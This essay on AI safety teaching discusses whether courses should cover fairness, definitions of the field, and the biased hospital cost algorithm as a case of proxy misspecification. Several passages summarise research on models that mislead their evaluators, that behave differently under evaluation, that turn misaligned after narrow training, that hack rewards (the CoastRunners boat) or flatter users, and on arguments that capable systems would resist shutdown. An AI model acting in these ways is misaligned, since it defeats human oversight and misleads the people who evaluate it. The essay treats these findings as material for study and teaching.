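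Barak covered economics by inviting an economist, and an instructor could cover fairness the same way. At Princeton, a guest could have been found nearby. An instructor who accepts one session on war but refuses one on discrimination therefore needs a reason other than depth. The most likely reason is that war is more relevant to the course's subject.

### A shared question

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In a session on oversight, Henderson asked his Princeton students, "What if most humans can't even accomplish the task?" Raters who can't check an answer will reward whatever looks right. His suggested readings included a paper by Wen and colleagues, who found that this kind of training can make a model better at misleading the people who evaluate it. They also included one by Burns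 and colleagues, who used weaker models to supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

Barak raised a related problem in the comments on *Call for suggestions*. A model may be able to tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, and may behave differently in each. An auditor can test a lending model by submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the model cannot detect the audit. If a system could detect it, good results would be much weaker evidence of how the system behaves in real use.

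Another commenter there suggested teaching the barriers that rule out whole classes of solution. For example, if people get only one chance to make a superhuman system safe, a method that depends on first observing such a system won't help. Fairness researchers rarely work under that restriction. They can study a system already in use, show that it harms people and press for changes. Those changes come too late for the people already harmed but can still help others.

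These differences are real, and they make coherence the strongest of the four arguments when a course is actually about controlling very capable AI. Each week can build on the last, and a lecture on loan decisions would interrupt that sequence. Niekum's alignment course at Amherst is close to this model. Still, the two fields are not completely separate. Henderson's session on oversight also covered whose values a model should follow, and the fields may share more methods than the contrast suggests.

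The coherence argument is weaker for the broader courses. Barak's course had sessions on content moderation and emotional reliance on chatbots, and neither topic depends on AI being more capable than its overseers. When a commenter recommended more theory on how a weak agent can trust a stronger one, he replied that the question was close to his own research background but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". A survey of that kind can be excellent, but it can't exclude discrimination as off-topic when it already covers so much else. An instructor who relies on the coherence argument should be ready to cut economics and most of warfare as well, and would probably do better to call the course "AI alignment".

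### Neglect and scale

Effective altruists often compare causes by how much is at stake and how little attention the problem already gets. By that reasoning, an hour on overseeing advanced AI matters more because it may be the only one a student ever gets, while an hour on fairness adds a little to a subject the university already teaches. Harvard's list fits that description, with six course numbers against one. A catastrophe would also do vastly more harm, and someone who takes that seriously might want all 13 sessions spent on it even if they think it unlikely.

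The argument works only if catastrophic risk is important as well as neglected. Universities neglect many subjects because they don't matter much, so a lack of courses doesn't by itself show that a subject deserves more teaching. Experts also rank the risks differently, and a reader who thinks loss of control is close to impossible has no reason to be persuaded by how few courses cover it.

Even a course confined to catastrophic risk runs short of time. Kevin Frazier's *A template syllabus*, which law professors can adapt for their own courses, is designed for a 16-week semester. Frazier warns that it probably contains too much to cover in that time, and he moved many readings to a recommended list to keep the required ones manageable. A week on discrimination would have to replace material he already considered worth teaching.

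The claim of neglect is getting weaker, though. The instructor who counted only five alignment courses at major universities was writing in early 2024, and there have been many more since. Students can also learn the subject in reading groups, like the one MAIA runs at MIT. An instructor who relied on the claim three years ago should check whether it still holds on their own campus.

Fairness looks well covered to someone comparing courses across a whole university. But for a student whose only course on the effects of AI is the safety course, fairness is neglected if that course leaves it out. How much weight to give each view depends on how many such students there are.

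### The fear that present harms push out extreme ones

Some people worry that safety courses already give present harms too much room. A commenter on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* was glad Harvard had offered the class but uneasy about Barak's second job at OpenAI. The commenter pointed to an OpenAI blog post about wanting to develop systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. The commenter considered this at least as dangerous as creating mirror-life bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, and feared that in such courses the danger would be "brushed aside" in favour of short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

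Another commenter replied that an instructor's connection to OpenAI wasn't necessarily a problem, as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people find what AI companies do highly irresponsible. They somewhat trusted that Barak had handled it reasonably. Their greater worry was that people more concerned about catastrophe seldom get to teach such courses because of who gets hired in computer science.

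The schedule partly supports the first commenter's fear. Barak did give recursive self-improvement a full session in October 2025, and Harvard University's class posts on the forum LessWrong include a student's write-up of it. But the assigned reading was mostly about how fast AI might advance and how that could affect the economy. The class may or may not have discussed whether a company should attempt recursive self-improvement at all.

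The choice of guests is further evidence of this. The only guest listed for content policies worked at OpenAI, as did the only guest for economic impacts. For the session on scheming and deception, Barak invited speakers from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two organisations that study those dangers. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* gives an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get. He also disclosed the conflict of interest on the course page and told students that he would be just as pleased if they went to work for a competitor. Still, several students wanted more time to question the guests and more encouragement to challenge what they heard.

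None of this is an argument against teaching fairness in particular, because Harvard had no session on bias that could have displaced other material. If the worry is a company's influence, more independent speakers would address it better than a ban on teaching present harms.

### Problems that fall between two courses

The main objection to a clean division is that some problems belong to both fields, so each instructor can assume that the other teaches them. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Students in a safety class would test whether attackers can get past it. Students in a fairness class would learn to compare false positive rates between groups, but would more likely practise on loans or court decisions. Students in both classes might never check whether the filter discriminates by wrongly refusing biology students who write in Arabic more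 often than those who write in English.

Defenders of the division reply that a reading list can cover such cases. Frazier's template shows that a recommended list is easy to add, but Harvard's experience suggests that students may not read it. The head teaching assistant there wrote that the staff enforced even the assigned reading only lightly, and recommended somewhat more enforcement next time.

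A list of suggested projects has a similar weakness. Harvard's list included a benchmark for AI scams and a test of a theoretical model of how misinformation spreads, both of which could have taken students beyond the lectures. Students chose about five projects from the list, and the teaching assistant noticed that they preferred "flashy" topics they had already seen in class.

A paired course is a better answer where a university can manage it. Harvard's Fairness and Privacy has the same title in the law school and in computer science, and it covers conflicts between legal and statistical ideas of fairness, which two separate courses could miss. A safety instructor and a fairness instructor could pair their courses in the same way. At Princeton, Henderson has taught both the safety seminar and an undergraduate course on AI, law and public policy, so he knows what each one leaves out. A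 commenter on *Call for suggestions* recommended the two together.

A small joint seminar would need fewer resources. UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) covered AI safety, privacy and security in an hour a week, led by three professors, with talks by outside researchers. Only graduate students in computer science could enrol, and fairness wasn't in the title. But a similar seminar, held when students from both courses are free, would let a safety instructor keep fairness off the main syllabus and still cover the problems the two courses share.

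## The case for one subject covering every harm from AI

An instructor who leaves fairness to another course assumes that fairness and AI safety are separate subjects. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field would do better without that assumption. They discuss research rather than courses, but they defend in detail the kind of broad definition that Barak gave in 2023.

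### Two definitions of AI safety

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, so an audit of a hiring algorithm qualifies, and so does a theoretical study of whether a superintelligent agent would let people switch it off.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose the Catastrophic Conception, the view that AI safety is entirely or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. They find this view in mission statements and introductions to the field, and some sources start with a broad definition and then narrow towards it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first lists accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then names existential risk as the field's particular concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think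 many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but use the narrow one when deciding whose work counts as AI safety.

Advocates of a single subject are asking which definition of the term would be best, a project philosophers call conceptual engineering. Pointing out that most people use the term narrowly wouldn't refute them.

The history of the term "AI safety" doesn't settle arguments over a syllabus either, because neither side can claim the original meaning. *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the name around 2015 and stretched it to cover things like self-driving cars that don't crash, in order to look more legitimate. Others later popularised "existential safety" to undo the dilution. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and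 Habli (2025) start from the much older discipline of safety science, which dealt mainly with harm to health, property and the environment. By that standard, systemic injustice and human extinction are both later additions.

### Two tests for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a definition of the field should explain what unites its central research programmes, and that adopting the definition should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

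The first test is hard to pass because safety research is so varied. Some safety researchers ask whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, which is a philosophical question. Others build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike the ones a system was made for. The two groups share hardly any methods, but both are trying to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception explains less, because most technical safety research is experiments on existing models, and work on interpretability or on resisting attacks can help against harms of any size. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would also fail, because it would include projects with no common purpose.

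Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that experiments on today's models belong to the field because they are practice for tomorrow's. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this needs the extra premise that the lessons will carry over, and that the researchers who state it are those who already accept the narrow view. Two teams could run similar experiments and only one would get credit for doing safety research. That seems a fair complaint about gatekeeping in research, but the extra premise is useful in a classroom because students can argue about whether a given result would hold for a more capable system.

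For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, people choose projects by how much harm they expect to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the second, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. The third accepts only the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically exclude some good projects and some experts. They also worry that under a narrow definition, companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

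The comparison favors the first community, though probably not on purpose, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it chooses projects on merit. A real community could adopt their definition and still choose whatever is easiest to publish or fund. A broad label also has a political drawback that they don't consider. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests have lumped AI safety together with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction. Early safety work on language models made this tactic easier because racial and gender bias was one of its major targets. *Alignment and safety part one* leaves open how well the tactic has worked. Whether a broad definition reduces harm is therefore an empirical question that an argument about ideal communities can't answer.

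### What safety researchers publish

The first test depends partly on what the field's research is like. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain.

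Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that perform badly because some of their training labels are wrong. A lack of monitoring came second and badly specified systems third. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included the papers on existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy. She and Gyevnar conclude that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition and should welcome people who don't share the fear of extinction. They also say existential risk remains an important subject.

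Their search made that result more likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so the search will have picked up many papers on noisy data by people who never thought of themselves as safety researchers. The rule about motives should have removed some of them. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on catastrophic risk appears, and it found preprints only by following citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. They counted misalignment mostly under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth-largest group, so the small share for extinction doesn't mean that few papers dealt with misalignment.

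The review is less useful than its title suggests for an instructor deciding how to handle fairness. None of its eight risk types is discrimination, and its search included no terms for fairness or bias. Privacy appears only as part of two other types. A course that covered topics in the same proportions as these papers would look more like the technical courses at Amherst and Kharagpur than like CS 309 in Texas. The review is good evidence that "AI safety" has meant more than preventing extinction, but most of the other work it covers is reliability engineering.

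### Hate speech and bomb-making

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more directly for studying social and catastrophic harms together, on the grounds that the two are continuous. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb, and they trace both abilities to its initial training text. They also say that many of the catastrophes researchers describe are "scaled up" versions of harms that others already study. Their example is AI that undermines democratic processes until people lose political power for good.

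Experiments since then support part of the first claim. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concerns models that begin to misbehave in unrelated areas after extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona" in every such model they examined. They could make the wider misbehaviour more or less common by strengthening or weakening this pattern. That result should surprise a student who thinks of toxic language and misalignment as problems for two different professions.

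The role of the original text is less clear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Training on bad examples strengthened features connected with jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and turning up a single feature produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62%. Training on human-written documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial instructions and responses made from the same content did, so the form of the training examples matters as well as what they say.

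The remedies differ too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from the training data produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge even after people tampered with them. Removing toxic text doesn't seem to give similar protection. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed posts from 4chan, a notoriously toxic forum, into clean training text. Before any steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. After being steered away from toxicity, they were less toxic, up to a point, apparently because they had a clearer internal representation of what to avoid.

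*Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation. Filtering may work against knowledge, because a model can't easily use what it never learned, but it may fail against propensities such as rudeness, which require little precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

To explain how to build a bomb, a model must have the relevant knowledge and not refuse the request. The failure to refuse has much in common with hate speech, but the knowledge doesn't, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of the two harms is about half right. An instructor could still teach both in one session, since students would learn more from working out why the filter for one succeeds and the filter for the other fails than from studying either harm alone.

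The "scaled up" claim also has limits. Someone who understands how propaganda spreads is better prepared to think about AI and the collapse of democracy. However, voters misled at one election can change their minds at the next, and a permanent loss of political power would take that chance away. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that fixes for today's systems won't scale to superintelligence, by pointing to aviation, where inspectors developed strict standards over decades of learning from failures. Aviation is a good model for failures that people survive, but it doesn't help with the case that worries many safety researchers most, in which people get only one chance.

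Lamparth, who teaches the Stanford course, is more optimistic and reportedly believes that the same research can solve both near-term and long-term problems. He doesn't state this view in a 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, but his description of his work there may help explain it. He says he studies how AI systems learn what people want, when that learning fails, and how to make it reliable where nobody can simply check the answer. A chatbot that gives mental health support raises this problem now, and a system more capable than its supervisors would raise it later. Stanford (2025) scheduled sessions on both topics in the same term.

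For problems like these, Lamparth's view is convincing. He traces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, to how developers train it, and better training could protect a lonely teenager as well as a future supervisor. The view is harder to extend to a biased lending model, which an auditor can check directly. An instructor who chose present-day harms only because they resemble future ones might teach sycophancy but leave out discrimination.

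### What the broad definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that even the Safety Conception excludes a good deal of AI ethics. Questions about power and legitimacy, such as who had the right to let software influence prison sentences, aren't naturally questions about reducing harm. Accountability is mainly about justice for people whom a system has already hurt. Some researchers value transparency for its own sake, whether or not it makes a system safer.

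Algorithmic recourse shows the difference. Researchers in this area look for ways to tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision, such as a slightly higher income. That can help the applicant understand or challenge the result, but the lender may keep using the same model. Research on how AI could help people flourish, perhaps through new forms of political representation, also falls outside the subject, because its purpose is to create a benefit.

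According to a footnote in *What Is AI Safety?*, safety research largely assumes that a certain outcome is harmful and can be measured, so work that questions either assumption often falls outside the field. This matters for teaching fairness because the definition easily covers comparing the false positive rates of a court's software across two groups, but not asking whether any statistic can capture fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that this debate affects whether fairness research could ever count as harm reduction.

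A course built on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition could teach students how to measure bias and skip the arguments about whether measuring it is enough. Students would still need an ethics course for those arguments. The boundary between the subjects isn't strict, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one project can serve several purposes and belong to more than one discipline. They list the private concentration of power as a safety topic but place many other questions about power outside safety. An instructor could probably include legitimacy, but the definition wouldn't require it.

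### Whether catastrophic risk would lose its priority

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority in a broader field. This answers a possible worry among people who fear extinction, that a broader field would do less to prevent it. A community that chooses on merit would still put work on catastrophes first if that work prevents the most harm. If other work prevents more, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini briefly say they suspect, then putting catastrophic risk first is the less safe choice.

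The reply is logically sound, but the aside shows why some people find the proposal threatening. Its supporters are asking people who expect AI to endanger humanity within decades to exchange a guaranteed place for a fair contest, and the supporters expect that place to shrink. Both sides could agree to rank research by the harm it prevents and still disagree completely about the ranking, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can do much about it now.

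Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that talk of extinction usefully concentrates attention and money. She accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does damage when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance. She argues that visible short-term successes could help sustain long-term work on existential risk. That may be true, but she offers no evidence that support gained this way would reach the long-term work.

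### From a field to a 12-week course

A department could accept the Safety Conception and still teach fairness and the control of advanced AI in separate courses, describing both as AI safety. Biology includes both cells and forests, but they don't have to be taught in the same term. Accepting the definition would change what the instructor says in the first lecture of the course on controlling advanced AI, and perhaps the course's title, but it wouldn't add any sessions on bias.

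In practice, people who define the field broadly often leave fairness out. Barak did so at Harvard, judging by the session titles, and the Kharagpur course has the same gap. Kirk-Giannini himself is another example. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of approaches to safety by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), describes a field that works to mitigate the harms caused by AI systems. Its abstract names ethical AI (giving systems human values and principles), scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility (keeping a system open to correction by people). They chose areas where philosophers can contribute most, which is a sensible way to limit a review. Instructors also have to limit their courses, and the broad definition doesn't help them choose what to include.

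Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose merit as the standard for research, but applied to courses it could lead to very different syllabi. Suppose an instructor with 12 weeks thinks that time spent on catastrophic risk is worth three times as much as time spent on present-day harms. If each week on a subject were as useful as the one before, the instructor should spend all 12 on catastrophic risk. But extra weeks usually become less useful once students know the basics. If the value of more time on a subject halves whenever the time already spent on it doubles, the best division is nine weeks on catastrophic risk and three on present-day harms. More time is then worth the same on either subject (3/9 = 1/3), so moving an hour from one to the other would gain nothing.

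The numbers are invented, but they show that the same ranking of harms can justify leaving fairness out or giving it a quarter of the term. How quickly additional teaching on a topic becomes less useful matters as much as which harm is worse. In the Toronto studies, a modest number of ethics modules seemed to be enough, which suggests that the benefit falls quickly. If so, present-day harms deserve some time even from an instructor who cares mostly about extinction, and extinction deserves some time from one who cares mostly about discrimination.

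What is worth teaching also differs from what is worth researching. A research project on a rare catastrophe may be worth funding because one team could make a breakthrough. Most students in a survey course will never do such research, and some will soon be building hiring tools or deciding whether to buy them. Although nobody has measured the effect, an hour spent teaching these students about bias might prevent more harm than an hour on superintelligence, even if superintelligence is the greater danger.

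A broad definition of AI safety also has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the broad view of AI safety to making America's workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination and for workers who lose their jobs. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the broader definition is good overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the term stops being useful. They suggest that some boundaries help people assign responsibility and choose methods. A course that tried to cover every harm equally would soon run into the same problem.

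Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice is more modest. They want researchers who study toxic language to follow work on interpretability, and those who study deception by AI to draw on research about misinformation. An instructor could use the second pairing directly. Henderson's Princeton reading list already included the paper by Wen and colleagues on models that mislead their evaluators. Adding one paper on why people believe false claims online would show students the same human weakness in two settings, and would take perhaps half a session.

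## Teaching bias as an example of misalignment

An instructor can cover bias in a safety course without defining the field broadly, by teaching it as an example of misalignment, the course's main subject. Eleni Angelou's *Teaching* lists four semesters of an AI safety course at Queens College in New York, from autumn 2023 to spring 2025. Before the last semester, she wrote *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, which lists five things that can go wrong.

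Students may decide that alignment is a lost cause, or get more excited about building powerful systems than about making them safe. They may hear about the threat without the history or philosophy to make sense of it, or finish the course with no idea what to do next. The other problem is the question about sexist or racist algorithms. Angelou reads the question as implying that AI ethics matters more than alignment. She answers that these algorithms are misalignment "happening right now" and adds that AI ethics shouldn't oppose AI safety.

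Angelou also says that these problems have mostly not come up in her own classes. Her two-sentence answer is advice about a question she expects, and she doesn't report how students received it. She doesn't suggest a particular algorithm or say how much time to spend on it.

### Angelou's course

The 15-week syllabus in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* combines philosophy, AI safety, and the study of science, technology and society (STS), which looks at how technology and social life shape each other. Angelou, who designed it, trained in all three fields and wanted an introduction that didn't just copy the standard AI safety curriculum. She assumed her students would know nothing about AI and perhaps little philosophy.

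The course spent its first three weeks on what AI is and how it works, the next four on the future of humanity, and two more on the basics of AI safety, such as how a machine might learn values and why intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. It then covered the singularity, consciousness, the ethics of risky technologies and what we owe to future people. It ended with a week on technical alignment and a week on governance.

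Science and technology studies (STS) made up the smallest share of the reading. The clearest example was a chapter on risk and responsibility in week 12 by Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar in the field. No week had bias or fairness in its title. The reading closest to those topics was probably a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues in week 5, which includes discrimination among many other harms.

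One reader of the syllabus pointed out that nearly all the required reading came from a perspective close to effective altruism, and asked how students would know which claims other academics reject. Another wanted less effective altruism and more technical alignment. A full session on a biased algorithm could help with both complaints by introducing scholars from outside that perspective and giving students data to work through.

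Angelou (2025), in *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025*, describes an online course with no set meeting times. A student watching a recorded lecture alone can't stop the instructor to ask about racist algorithms, so the instructor has to anticipate the question and answer it in the lecture.

### The hospital algorithm

A good case to teach comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues obtained the scores from one widely used product and the medical records of the patients it had scored, and published the results in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

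The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions,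 so an accurate forecast of cost understated Black patients' need. This bias appeared even though the software didn't use race as an input.

In an invented example, two patients both have a need of 10, but the second has only 70% of the first one's access to care, so their care costs 10 and 7. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8, it takes the first patient and turns away the second, who is just as ill. The first patient would qualify with a need of 8, but the second would qualify only with a need of about 11.4 (8/0.7). Better predictions wouldn't help, because 10 and 7 are the correct costs. Lowering the cut-off to 7 would admit the second patient, but also people with full access and a need of only 7.

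Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the real effect by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it relies on knowing how ill everyone turned out to be. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. This comparison gives students a better idea of what changing the target can achieve.

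The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers and the company were still working on a version for future release.

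Later researchers made the case a standard warning. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* lists it under "label bias" and has reviewers ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. The checklist doesn't measure bias, though, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

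### From medical costs to rewards

Reward misspecification means giving an AI system a measure of success that differs from what its designers want. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a well-known example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, without finishing the race.

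The hospital software had no reward in this sense, because its developers trained it to match past examples. But the two cases have the same structure.

| Step | Hospital software | Two invented patients | Boat-racing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Find the patients who most need extra care | Treat needs of 10 and 10 alike | Finish the race |
| Proxy | Next year's medical costs | Costs of 10 and 7 | Points in the game |
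| Optimisation | Fit a model to past insurance claims | Predict 10 and 7 exactly | Try many actions and repeat those that score well |
| Gap | Patients with less access get lower scores for the same need | Only one patient passes the cut-off of 8 | Circling earns points without finishing |

The comparison is weakest on optimisation. The boat found a trick its designers hadn't expected, and a more capable agent might find stranger ones. The hospital software only learned a pattern already in the data. Once it predicted costs perfectly, more training couldn't widen the gap. The case therefore teaches students a lot about choosing the wrong target, but little about what happens when a system searches for ways to exploit one.

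A recommender system, such as the software that chooses the next video, is a useful example to teach between the two. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms applied to human behaviour often predict something other than what their designers hope for. A recommender may predict what people will click on when its designers hope to learn what they value. It also affects what people see next, and so influences the behaviour it later learns from much more directly than the hospital software did. A course can then move easily to chatbots that learn to please their raters.

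Angelou's answer is too broad if she means that all sexist and racist algorithms work like this. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from mismeasured proxies differs from bias caused by the other mechanisms researchers have described, and is harder to detect. A face recognition system trained on too few dark-skinned faces may have the right target but too little data, which is closer to distributional shift. When an advertiser uses a website's targeting tools to keep Black people from seeing housing adverts, the tools do what the advertiser wants, so the problem is misuse. Conflicts between fairness metrics are a separate problem, since they can remain even when everyone agrees on the target.

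Other instructors have chosen examples whose causes are harder to separate. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.2* uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016 and was soon posting hate speech. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and blamed trolls for teaching it to do this. Tay is a more entertaining example than the hospital software's billing forecast, but students have to separate the badly chosen objective from the attack. The proxy is easier to see in the hospital example because nobody attacked the software.

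### What the example lacks

Gabriel and Ghazavi set out an argument, made by Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly capable system with almost any objective would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The hospital software was not an agent with goals. The hospital could stop using it at any time, and the software could not prevent that.

Like a lending model, it couldn't detect an audit or hide anything from one. The secrecy around it was commercial. Companies seldom let outsiders examine such products, so most researchers have to test them from the outside.

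Finally, people could check the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues compared them with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Nobody would have equivalent records for an AI system whose work goes beyond human understanding. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe proposals for supervising such a system, including splitting a judgement into parts small enough for people to assess and having two systems debate in front of a human judge.

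Even so, some lessons carry over, including that a test based on a proxy won't reveal the proxy's flaws. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs, so a biased product could score well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about conventional validity checks, which the software would have passed because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. Developers have the same problem when they both train and evaluate a chatbot on raters' approval.

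Another lesson is that putting a person in charge of the final decision may not fix much. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors had information about their patients that the software lacked, yet the outcome was close to a random choice. This should worry anyone who plans to make advanced AI safe by having a person approve its suggestions, although the doctors weren't looking for errors in the software.

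The repair applies less well to advanced AI. The researchers could replace cost with a count of illnesses because hospitals already recorded illnesses, and the company could plan a better version after the first had done harm. An instructor who presents the 84% reduction as a model for controlling advanced AI assumes that a better measure exists and that there will be time to use it.

### Borrowing other people's injuries

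Sick people missed out on care, and students hear about them mainly as a way to understand misalignment. Critics could reasonably call this co-optation, meaning that one field takes over another's cases and credibility for its own purposes. Angelou's advice is open to this criticism because the biased algorithm comes up only when a student challenges the course, and is used to show that the course was right.

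In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about research. They observe that people in AI safety often describe harms such as toxic speech as part of "the alignment problem", and argue that a narrow technical focus, combined with talk of a threat to human survival, helps developers evade accountability. In the hospital case, saying "the algorithm was misaligned" leaves out the company that chose the target and the hospitals that bought the product.

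The evidence for this complaint is thinner than for the paper's main finding. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on people's preferences instead. They drew the sample from papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training with human feedback, so some reliance on preferences was to be expected. They cite earlier critics for the point about accountability and don't test it against the 94 papers.

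The best reply is that it is fine to use a real injury to teach a general lesson, as medical schools routinely do, provided that students also learn about the injury. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, spends about half of an MIT economics lecture on the hospital study as an application of a general point about prediction. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, assign the study to data science students at New York University, along with an essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus on tracing the causes of discrimination in data. Students in either course should be able to spot the same mistake at another hospital.

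A safety course can meet that standard if it teaches the whole case, including who chose the target and what they did when they learned of the problem, before drawing the comparison. Grading students on finding a bad proxy in another public service would help. If the course spends only five minutes on the case before moving on to superintelligence, the objection seems right to me, partly because that is discourteous but mostly because students can't learn either subject in so little time.

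### Injustice as a technical error

Ruha Benjamin raised a different objection in *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the study. She warned against letting the "bias" of algorithms overshadow the discrimination around them. In her view, Black patients don't "cost less" so much as people and institutions value them less. She also rejected explanations based on patients' lack of trust, because she thought the medical industry hadn't earned that trust.

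Some later accounts support her concern. The bias checklist attributes the lower costs to Black patients being "less likely to seek or receive care", but its entry on the case doesn't explain why they are.

In the example of the two invented patients, the hospital has two possible remedies. If it measures need directly, both patients get into the programme, but the second still has only 70% of the first one's access to all other care. If it removes the difference in access instead, both patients cost 10 and the original software selects both. A purely technical lesson on misspecification leads naturally to the first remedy, and students could easily leave without thinking of the second.

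An instructor can answer much of this by asking whose goal the software was meant to serve. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the programme existed at least partly to reduce costs, so cost was a reasonable thing to predict. From an insurer's point of view, the software may have been fairly well aligned, though total cost wasn't the ideal target because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. When the researchers trained a model to predict avoidable costs instead, Black patients made up 21.0% of the highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Much of the bias was therefore a mistake even for someone who cared only about money. The case for reducing it further depends on what the hospital owes its patients.

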